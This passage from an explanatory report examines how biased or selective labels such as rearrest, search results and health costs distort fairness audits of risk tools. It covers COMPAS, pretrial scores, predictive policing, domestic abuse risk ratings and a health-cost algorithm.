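Let TP, FP, FN and TN be the recorded true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, each as a share of the group. A hidden reoffender with a flag is really a true positive, although the records show a false positive. One without a flag is really a false negative, although the records show a true negative. Moving these people to the correct cells gives

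true false positive rate = (FP − α₁) / (FP + TN − α)

true false negative rate = (FN + α₀) / (FN + TP + α)

true positive predictive value = (TP + α₁) / (TP + FP).

For a given α, the only unknown is how many of the hidden reoffenders the tool flagged, so the two extreme cases give the bounds. If the tool flagged none of them, the true false positive and false negative rates are at their highest and the predictive value is at its lowest. If it flagged all of them, the reverse is true.

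### COMPAS with equal reoffending rates

The recorded rearrest rates in the COMPAS data were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. Because unequal base rates tend to produce unequal error rates, people sometimes infer that the error rate disparities are harmless and would disappear if the groups reoffended at the same rate.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this by setting α at 0.12 for White defendants and assuming that police had arrested every Black reoffender. Under these assumptions, the true reoffending rates are equal, and about 295 of the 2,454 White defendants in ProPublica's data were hidden reoffenders. The table shows the results of applying the formulas to those data.

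| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, on the records | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, on the records | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, if the tool flagged no hidden reoffenders | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, if it flagged 40% of them | 19% | 51% | 73% |
| White, if it flagged 52% of them | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, if it flagged all of them | 5% | 37% | 94% |

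However the tool scored the hidden reoffenders, White defendants still have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants. If the two groups reoffend at the same rate, they cannot match on both error rates. The share of a group that a tool flags equals p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the reoffending rate. If all these rates were the same for both groups, the tool would flag the same share of each, but COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of White defendants.

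Under most assumptions about the hidden reoffenders, the actual disparities are larger than the recorded ones. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if the tool flagged fewer than 23 percent of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if it flagged more than 52 percent, so both gaps can't narrow at once. Between those figures, both widen.

Fifty-two percent is also the share of arrested White reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged. The gap in false negative rates would therefore narrow only if the tool flagged a larger share of the reoffenders police missed than of those they caught, which Fogliato and colleagues consider unlikely. They also simulated cases in which the chance of arrest rose or fell with a person's risk. In both, the reoffenders police missed had both high and low scores, so the extreme rows of the table are probably too pessimistic or too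 optimistic.

Northpointe defended COMPAS by saying that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, but this also depends on the records. If both groups had reoffended at the same rate, a flag would have been equally reliable only if the tool had flagged about 11 percent of the hidden White reoffenders. If it had flagged 52 percent of them, a flag would have been correct for 77 percent of White defendants and 63 percent of Black defendants.

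None of this shows that the groups reoffended equally, because the value of 0.12 is an assumption chosen to test an argument about base rates. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made a mistake in building its data set that raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

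### Is fairness costly?

The choice of label also affects how much accuracy fairness constraints appear to lose. Critics argue that the constraints make predictions less accurate, so courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that researchers measure this loss of accuracy against rearrest. When labels are biased, as in Blum and Stangl's hiring example, a constraint can increase errors measured against the recorded labels while reducing errors measured against the true outcomes.

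Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that the recorded loss is a poor measure of the true loss, but it can be either too high or too low. Enforcing equal false positive rates on the perfect tool described above would create true errors where there had been none. They also write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. Victim surveys do provide such evidence for serious violence, although not for crime in general.

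The sensitivity analysis gives their argument some support in the case of COMPAS. Fogliato and colleagues compared four ways of flagging about 30 percent of the defendants. Two were ordinary tools, namely COMPAS with a higher cut-off and a standard regression model. The other two used methods designed to reduce differences in error rates measured against the records. With the ordinary tools, the true error rates could not be equal under any pattern of hidden White reoffending with α up to 0.2. With the other two, they could be equal once α exceeded 0.08. Constraints based on biased labels could therefore have made the tool fairer when judged by the true outcome too, but only under some of the possible patterns.

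### Small errors that change a verdict

Findings about calibration can depend on far fewer people. In the recorded data, COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of whether Black and White defendants with the same score have the same rearrest rate. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that it would fail if 20 White defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being recorded. That is less than 1 percent of the White defendants.

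This is a worst case, because it puts every hidden reoffender where the rates already differed most. But even when the researchers spread them out, by capping the number at each score at a tenth of the number police had arrested, 30 were enough to make COMPAS fail. In a different test, which fits one overall difference between the groups, COMPAS could fail with α at 0.04 and would fail at 0.07, whatever scores the hidden reoffenders had.

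A tool can also fail the test when reoffending is measured by arrests but pass it when hidden reoffending is counted. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing had found that its risk assessment tool seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they built their own from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Their tool had the same problem, since White offenders had fewer new arrests than Black offenders with the same score.

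The records covered 31,607 White offenders, 13,552 of whom were recorded as reoffending. The tool could have been calibrated if another 1,001 had reoffended without being recorded. Police would have needed to miss only 6.9 percent of White reoffenders, provided that the missing cases were at the scores where they made the most difference. With α above about 0.13, the tool could have underestimated White offenders' risk.

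The obvious way for the commission to correct the apparent bias is to lower White offenders' scores, which would increase the difference in how courts treat the two groups. If a small difference in the chance of arrest explains the miscalibration, that correction would also make the scores less accurate predictions of reoffending.

### What the bounds assume

To simplify the main analysis, Fogliato and colleagues assume that police never arrest an innocent person and that they arrest every Black person who reoffends. They call both assumptions implausible. The second is less strict than it sounds if α means the extra hidden reoffending among White defendants, but the calculations change when police miss reoffenders in both groups.

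If 10 percent of Black defendants and 22 percent of White defendants in Broward County were hidden reoffenders, the true reoffending rates would again be equal, at about 61 percent. The false positive rate could then be anywhere from 31 to 56 percent for Black defendants and from 0 to 37 percent for White defendants. These ranges overlap, so the false positive rates could now be equal. But the calculation about the share of people flagged still applies, so the false negative rates would then have to differ.

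Stronger assumptions produce narrower ranges. If police miss reoffenders at random within each group, the recorded false negative rate is correct, as in Blum and Stangl's proof. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reproduced the COMPAS bounds with a general computer method and then varied the assumptions. Assuming that detection was unrelated to the tool's inputs fixed the false negative rate and greatly narrowed the other ranges. Assuming that every error was a false record of reoffending rather than a missed offence gave different bounds. They warn that an unrealistic assumption can give false confidence, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

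The assumption about which group has more hidden reoffenders is weakest for violent crime. In the 16 states described earlier, Black people were less likely than White people to be arrested for robberies and assaults that police knew about. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records in Presence of Unreported Crimes*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) also accounted for crimes that police never heard about. They used a victim survey to estimate how likely each type of incident was to reach the police, then gave more weight to recorded crimes of the types that victims seldom report.

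The police learned of about half of violent offences, and about a fifth led to an arrest. Victims reported crimes by Black offenders slightly more often, but those crimes led to arrest less often. After the researchers accounted for the circumstances of the crimes, the racial differences were small, except that White robbers were still more likely to be arrested. So an audit of violent rearrest may need similar values of α for both groups, or a higher one for Black defendants.

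Some of the conclusions would reverse if undetected reoffending were more common among Black defendants. Suppose, for example, that in the COMPAS data the White records were accurate, but 5 percent of Black defendants had reoffended without being arrested, and the tool flagged them at the same rate as the reoffenders who were arrested. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45 to 42 percent, and the predictive value would rise from 63 to 69 percent. The records would have overstated the gap in false positive rates.

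Label bias can also affect groups defined by offense rather than race. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato and colleagues warn that risk assessment tools may underestimate how likely sex offenders in particular are to reoffend, and an audit based on rearrest would not find the problem, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

### Four scores in Harris County

The bounds show the possible effects of hidden offending, but they do not estimate how much there is. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated this amount and used the estimate to test four risk scores in current use. Two come from the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial. The others are the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale from England and Wales.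 None uses race as an input, and the researchers could calculate all four themselves because the formulas are published.

One study took a random sample of 10,000 people from the criminal records of Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012. It compared the scores of Black and White people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence, and found small differences. When it matched people on estimated offences instead of arrests, the differences were several times larger.

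| Score | Gap when matched on arrests | Gap when matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Each figure shows how much higher Black people's scores were than White people's on average, as a percentage of the score's range. In the paper's abstract, the largest gap is 11.0 percent. The Public Safety Assessment's score for any new arrest runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1 percent is about a third of a point.

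To see why the gap grows, suppose police arrest Black drug users for 10 percent of their offences and White drug users for 5 percent. A Black man and a White man with two drug arrests each would get similar scores, but on average the White man would have committed 40 offences and the Black man 20. If both had committed 20, the Black man would have two arrests on average and the White man one, so the Black man would tend to get a higher score, a difference that is hidden when people are matched on arrests.

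To estimate the hidden offences, Zilka and colleagues first used national surveys to estimate how often offending leads to arrest, by age, sex and race. The surveys asked people about their own drug offences and drunk driving, and asked victims about violence and property crime. The researchers then divided each group's arrests by this rate to estimate its total offences. Finally, they randomly assigned the offences that had not led to arrest to people in the sample, with a higher chance for those who had more arrests of the same type.

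### Which assumptions carry the result

The survey arrest rates almost guarantee the direction of the result. If Black people are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, and scores rise with the number of recorded offences, matching on conduct must produce a larger gap. The study estimates the size of this effect, which depends heavily on drug offences and drunk driving. An earlier version, *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), estimated that Black men over 30 were about two and a half times as likely as White men of that age to be arrested for those offences.

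These rates are national averages, and Harris County may differ. Zilka and colleagues tested a larger racial difference there by multiplying the arrest rates for Black people by five, which roughly doubled most of the gaps. They did not test a smaller difference, reasoning that it would not increase the harm, so their results don't show how far the gaps would shrink if police in Harris County were more even-handed than the national average.

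Another weakness of the drug figures is that the survey gives the share of drug users whom police arrested, not the share of drug offences that led to arrest. If users in one group take drugs more often than users in another, the estimates of hidden offences will be wrong.

Two further assumptions concern who committed the hidden offences. The parameter λ is the share of the estimated crime assigned to people with an arrest record. In the main results it is 1, so none of the crime is assigned to people whom police never arrested. Estimating λ from data instead made the gaps slightly smaller. The second parameter, ω, sets how strongly a person's arrests predict their hidden offences. Zilka and colleagues know of no public data that could measure it. When they varied ω from 1 to 10, the average gaps between Black and White people changed little.

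The averages hide some variation, though. The 2022 version compared people with the same score for any new arrest, and tried values of ω up to 100. Among people with low scores, White people were estimated to have committed more offences than Black people. Among people with high scores, the results were mixed and depended strongly on ω. The bias may therefore be least certain for the defendants whom judges are most likely to detain.

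The margins of error in the 2023 study are also narrower than the real uncertainty. They reflect variation across five runs with different random choices, but leave out any error in the arrest rates. The study lacked data for three of the nine factors in the Virginia tool, the tool with the largest gap. The victim survey was too small to give reliable arrest rates for Hispanic people, so the study used the rates for White people. The estimated gaps were below one percentage point and changed considerably with the assumptions.

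Even if the estimates are right, they concern past conduct. The study matched people on the offences they had already committed, which tests the scores for feature bias. It did not estimate who would reoffend, so it provides no false positive rates based on actual reoffending to compare with ProPublica's.

### What an audit on recorded labels can establish

Some fairness measures are less vulnerable to bad labels than others. Fawkes and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 14 data sets that fairness researchers often use, and calculated how unfair each model could be if some of the labels were wrong. Predictive parity was the most fragile, followed by false positive and false negative rates, and demographic parity was the most robust.

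Demographic parity is robust to biased labels because it compares the share of each group that a tool flags, which an auditor can count without labels. The finding that COMPAS flagged 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of White defendants does not depend on whom the police arrested later. But demographic parity does not measure whether the tool flagged the right people. An auditor needs outcome data to check that, and small errors in the data can distort the result. In census data on income, Fawkes and colleagues found that 5 percent of wrong labels, combined with 5 percent of people missing from the data, could hide the largest possible gap in error rates.

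An audit against arrests is valid when the question is about arrests. Jail officials forecasting how many released people will return to jail can use rearrest as the true outcome and test whether the forecasts are equally accurate for each group.

For questions about reoffending, an auditor can report how much hidden offending it would take to overturn each finding. In the COMPAS data, 20 hidden White reoffenders could overturn the finding that the tool was calibrated. Overturning the finding of a gap in false positive rates would take many more. If only the White records were incomplete, about 710 White defendants, or 29 percent, would have to be hidden reoffenders, all with low scores. If only the Black records were incomplete, about 500 Black defendants, or 14 percent, would have to be hidden reoffenders, all with medium or high scores. Local surveys of victims and offenders could help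 an auditor judge whether numbers that large are plausible.

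## Labels that exist only where someone looked

Some people have no label at all, unlike the hidden reoffenders in the COMPAS audit, whose labels were wrong. This happens when labels are selective, meaning that they exist only for people on whom an official took a particular action. Selective labels arise in many of the decisions that agencies want to automate.

| Decision | Who gets a label | What nobody learns |
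|---|---|---|
| An officer chooses whom to search | People the officer searches | Whether the others were carrying contraband |
| A judge decides whom to release on bail | Defendants the judge releases | Whether the detained defendants would have reoffended |
| A bank decides who gets a loan | Borrowers | Whether the rejected applicants would have repaid |
| A welfare office picks claims to investigate | Claimants it investigates | Whether the other claims were fraudulent |

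### Missing labels and wrong labels

A wrong label looks like any other, so it is harder to spot than a missing one, which leaves a visible gap in the data. The two problems also need different remedies. Searching a random sample of pedestrians would provide labels for people whom officers normally ignore, but a label would still be wrong if the officer planted drugs or missed them.

The two problems often occur together, as in bail. Suppose half the defendants in each of two groups show a warning sign that the judge notices but nobody records. If released, 60 percent of those with the sign would reoffend, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The judge releases everyone in Group A but only those without the sign in Group B. Of the people released, 35 percent in Group A and 10 percent in Group B reoffend. If police arrest 20 percent of the reoffenders in Group A and 40 percent in Group B,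 the recorded rates are 7 and 4 percent.

In both groups, 35 percent would have reoffended if the judge had released everyone. The missing labels make Group B look safer than Group A, and the unequal policing makes it look more dangerous. With these numbers, the first effect is larger. If police caught 80 percent of the reoffenders in Group B, its recorded rate would be 8 percent, higher than Group A's. Someone who saw only the recorded rates could not tell how much either problem had contributed.

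### What a model learns from biased searches

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that critics' common warning about training on past decisions, "bias in, bias out", holds only for some ways of building the label.

In their model, officers search people for contraband. They know each person's recorded features X (such as age and location), race R, and other information U that never enters the data, such as how the person behaved. R is 1 for Black people and 0 for White people. Finding contraband is worth 1 to an officer and a search costs c. Biased officers also get an extra payoff τ from searching a Black person, so they search whenever

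Pr(Y* = 1 | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR,

where Y* = 1 means that the person is carrying contraband. If c is 0.5 and τ is 0.45, officers search White people whose risk is at least 50 percent and Black people whose risk is at least 5 percent.

In a hypothetical example, half the people in each of two groups show a cue that officers see but do not record. Sixty percent of people with the cue carry contraband, compared with 10 percent of those without it, so the true rate in each group is 35 percent. Officers search everyone in Group B but only people with the cue in Group A. Developers then build a model whose inputs include each person's group but not the cue.

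| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 60% | 35% |
| Contraband found, counting unsearched people as innocent | 30% | 35% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |
| True rate of carrying contraband | 35% | 35% |

The model trained only on search results gives Group B, the over-searched group, the lower score. That score is correct because officers searched everyone in Group B, but Group A's score is too high because they searched only its more suspicious members. An automated rule that searched anyone scoring at least 50 percent would search all of Group A and nobody in Group B.

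Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In their first theorem, they show that as τ rises, the prediction of a model trained on the searched sample falls or stays the same for Black people with any given recorded features. To prove this, they split a person's risk into the average for people with the same recorded features and a remainder that only the officer can see. Officers search when the remainder exceeds a cut-off. More bias lowers the cut-off, so the people searched include some with smaller remainders, and their average remainder falls.

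The two other theorems describe bias inheritance. If developers train a model to predict whether officers search someone, or whether they search someone and find contraband, its predictions for Black people rise or stay the same as τ rises, because lowering the cut-off can add searches and discoveries but cannot remove any. In all three cases, predictions for White people do not change, because the officers' rule for searching them does not change.

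Bias reversal also occurs when discrimination produces fewer labels. If a manager hires Black applicants only when they seem exceptionally good, the ones he hires will tend to perform better than their recorded qualifications suggest. A model trained on employees' performance will then overrate Black applicants. A lender who holds one group to a higher standard has the same effect on a model of repayment.

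The result depends on officers using information that is missing from the data. If they did not, people with the same recorded features would be equally risky whether or not officers searched them, and more searches would not change the average risk among those searched. The result also assumes that the outcome of each search is recorded correctly. Rambachan and Roth show that random errors in officers' judgement need not overturn the result, but they note that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping, might. If the model cannot use race, the direction of the effect depends on how well race can be predicted from the other inputs and on which people the extra searches add to the data.

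They tested the theorems on data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which recorded more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. Using only stops that led to a search, they estimated each person's risk from the recorded features and the officer's stated reasons. They then deleted the results of lower-risk searches, with a different cut-off for each race, to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias against Black people increased, the model trained on the remaining results put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the other two models put more there. The exercise confirms that the effect can appear in realistic data, but it cannot show what people the real officers never searched were carrying.

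### Audits of people whom police stopped

Selective records can also hide discrimination. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, consider studies that use stop records to test whether police use more force against minorities. If officers stop White people only for serious matters such as assault, but also stop minorities for jaywalking, the two sets of stops are not comparable.

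Suppose officers encounter 100 White civilians and 100 minority civilians committing assault, and the same numbers jaywalking. They stop everyone except the White jaywalkers. They use force on 20 of the White civilians, all stopped for assault, and on 28 of the minority civilians, 24 stopped for assault and 4 for jaywalking. Because only stops are recorded, the rate of force in the data is 20 percent for White civilians and 14 percent for minority civilians, even though officers used force on more minority civilians in the same situations.

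Comparing only people stopped for assault would reveal the difference, but records do not always contain everything that led to a stop. Gaebler and others defended comparing people whom police have already stopped, under an assumption they called subset ignorability. Knox and colleagues object that the assumption will rarely hold when stops are biased. In the example, it would require people stopped for jaywalking to face the same chance of force as people stopped for assault.

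### Why arrests usually carry the bias forward

Arrest records mostly resemble the second row of the contraband table. If police never investigate someone, the data show no arrest rather than a missing outcome, and a developer who uses arrest as the label counts that person as a non-offender. The detection identity therefore applies here too, and searching one group more raises its recorded rate even if both groups offend at the same rate.

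Some arrests are closer to the third row. When officers can arrest people on little evidence, a model that predicts arrests is partly predicting the officers' choices.

Fraud investigations can produce data like the first row when an agency trains a model only on claims it has investigated. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, report that the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The city reweighted the training data to reduce the difference, then piloted the model on new applications in 2023. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city abandoned the model.

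Bias reversal does not explain the first result. If investigators had checked foreign applicants on weaker grounds and recorded the results accurately, the model should have given those applicants lower scores. Perhaps investigators had not used weaker grounds, or were quicker to record a violation when the applicant was foreign. Unequal rates of actual violations could also produce unequal false positive rates, as in the COMPAS dispute. The past investigations alone were not enough to tell which explanation was right. They were also a poor guide to new applicants, because investigators had chosen whom to investigate.

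### Feedback in predictive policing

Selection becomes harder to correct when officials use a model's predictions to choose where to look next. The best-known example is place-based predictive policing, in which software divides a city into small areas and lists those where it predicts the most crime. Police then patrol the listed areas, and what they record there can influence later predictions.

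PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, published a formula that estimates the rate of crime in area n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μₙ is the area's long-term rate, and the sum covers earlier recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by an amount that depends on θ, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. The formula has no term for how many officers were there to notice the crime.

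In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate where people used drugs, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-White, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

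Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. Black residents would have been about twice as likely as White residents to live in areas where it sent police, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In a second simulation, they assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The extra crimes widened the gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and others.

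The study shows how biased records could mislead the software, but The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that it contained no predictions that PredPol had made for police. The researchers chose the 20 percent increase themselves, and national survey data could miss local concentrations of drug use. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, makes clear that the comparison also assumes people commit drug offences where they live. PredPol has said that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests.

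A simpler model shows why such a loop may not correct itself. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes work by Ensign and others that represents the process as an urn of coloured balls, with a different colour for each neighbourhood. Police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

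Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for one neighbourhood and 40 for another, and police discover a crime on half their patrols in each. If they make 100 patrols in those proportions, they discover 30 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. Each discovery adds a ball, so the urn then holds 90 and 60. The split is still 60 to 40, even though crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods. Chance can move the split in either direction, but it has no tendency to move towards 50 to 50.

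If crime is even slightly more common in one neighbourhood, almost all the balls are eventually that neighbourhood's, and almost all patrols go there. Dividing discoveries by patrols would remove the distortion in this example, since both places yield half a crime per patrol, but this correction works only while police keep patrolling both.

### Crimes that victims report

Developers reply that their systems mostly use crimes the public reports, such as burglary, rather than crimes officers discover. These reports weaken the feedback loop because residents can call the police no matter where officers patrol. In Ensign's model, using reports alone prevents the loop if the reports accurately reflect crime.

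Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when victims in some districts report crime less often than victims in others. They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which between 13 and 33 percent of victims, depending on the district, had told the police. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes and had it choose 50 hot spots a day, each one kilometre square. They then compared its choices with the areas that had the most simulated crime, including crime that went unreported.

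| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Predicted hot spots, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126% |

Victims were more common in Usaquén than in Kennedy, but about 2.3 percent of Usaquén's residents were victims who told the police, compared with 3.6 percent of Kennedy's. The model therefore moved hot spots away from places where people seldom reported crime. An area in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it.

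The simulation favours the model, because the simulated crimes follow the same type of mathematical process that the model assumes. Even so, dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate only partly corrected the predictions. Many districts then had about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because the adjustment raised the prediction for every square in a district by the same proportion.

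The direction of such errors in an American city is hard to guess. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults where the victim and the offender were both Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. Relying on victims' reports could therefore send too many patrols to some Black neighbourhoods, for reasons unrelated to where police had patrolled before.

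### Trials on real patrols

The most direct test of racial bias comes from Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed an experiment in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 by 500 feet. The map came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

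The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and comparison days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third.

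This is good evidence that, for these crimes, the software did not make arrests much more racially unequal than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either set of arrests was fair. Brantingham and colleagues, a team of three that included two co-founders of PredPol, acknowledge this and note that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The experiment was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. The algorithm's and the analysts' maps alternated within the same divisions, so crimes recorded on algorithm days could influence the later maps of both. The experiment therefore does not contradict the Oakland simulation, which concerned drug offences and how records accumulate over time.

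*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compared boxes that received patrols with similar boxes that did not. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to select boxes. The software kept generating the old boxes but stopped sending them to officers, so they could serve as a comparison group. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved nearby.

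Racial disparities in arrests nevertheless increased. For serious violence, they increased because arrests of White people fell. For traffic incidents, there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. When patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries enter the data and the area's predicted risk falls. But patrols also uncover traffic offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, and training a model on those offences leads to more patrols there.

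Police still use predictive systems in 2026. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July, describes the evidence as mixed and recommends that agencies confirm that each tool works and add safeguards. SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists predicting crime hot spots among the current trials and applications in British policing.

Some American systems now select people rather than places. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units were analysing financial records and other data, then sending tips to local police. Officers stopped drivers they did not suspect of any specific crime. If the agency judged its methods by what those stops uncovered, it would learn nothing about similar drivers it had not selected.

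### Outcomes that the decision changes

Deterrence also makes predictions hard to check. If police patrol a street because a model predicts a burglary, and their presence scares the burglar away, the records make the prediction look wrong. The label may accurately record that no burglary occurred, but judging the prediction requires knowing what would have happened without the patrol.

Police in England and Wales face this problem with domestic abuse. Officers ask the victim a standard set of questions, then rate the risk as standard, medium or high. High-risk victims receive protective services. Suppose officers classify 100 victims as high risk, 40 of whom would suffer serious abuse again without help, and the services protect 20 of those 40. The records would show 20 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, even though 20 of those 80 warnings were correct, and more effective services would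 make the officers' predictions look even less accurate.

*An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) presents results from about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester between 2014 and 2019. The label was a repeat call to police about serious violence or a sexual offence within 12 months. Of the cases with such a call, officers had failed to classify 89 percent as high risk. They scored 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

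Grogger and his co-researchers examined how far successful interventions explained officers' apparently low skill at predicting further abuse. They estimated how much the intervention changed the chance of further abuse in each type of case, then used those estimates to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Some false alarms became correct warnings after this correction, but officers' skill still looked fairly low. The full study, *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026), reaches the same conclusion and finds that some predictions were worse than chance even after the correction.

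The size of the correction depends on how well the services worked. Grogger estimated that they reduced serious repeat abuse by only 0.7 percentage points, an effect he treated as zero, so few of the apparent false alarms would be cases where the services had prevented abuse. But this estimate assumes that, among cases with the same recorded details, officers' decisions to intervene were unrelated to how much danger the victim was in. If officers noticed unrecorded signs of danger and helped the victims who most needed it, the estimate would understate the benefit, and more of the apparent false alarms would have been correct predictions.

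The label could also hide a benefit, because a victim who has received help may trust the police more and call them about an attack she would not have reported before.

Criminal charges had a much larger estimated effect than the protective services, reducing serious repeat abuse by about 5 percentage points, or 40 percent of the usual rate. A model trained on these records without information about charges could therefore underestimate the danger in the kinds of cases that police usually charge. If police then brought fewer charges because of its low scores, they would remove the protection that had made those cases look safe.

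## Choosing and testing a better label

Developers can sometimes replace a biased label instead of correcting for its bias. The best-known example is the American health care tool mentioned earlier, which used patients' future costs to measure their needs. Developers can also test a label when nobody can observe the true outcome, as is usual with crime.

### A tool trained on costs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. The study used the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' costs, diagnoses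 and test results.

The tool's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included diagnoses, medication and past costs, but not race. Its label was the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 percent.

The tool would have passed an audit against costs, because Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). On a test of demographic parity, it would even have appeared to favour Black patients, who made up 12 percent of the sample but 18 percent of those it selected automatically.

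But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Cost understated Black patients' need because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

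Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to find transport or take time off work, and that distrust of doctors or discrimination by them may also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

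### What a new label changed

The study contains two estimates of how many more Black patients a fairer tool would select. The larger one comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. These swaps raised the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A hospital could not make them, because they rely on health data from the year the tool is meant to predict.

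The other estimate shows what a developer could achieve by changing only the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same kinds of inputs, again without race, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Selected patients' share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
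| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way also accounted for about 40 percent more of the chronic illness and about a quarter less of the spending than those selected by predicted cost.

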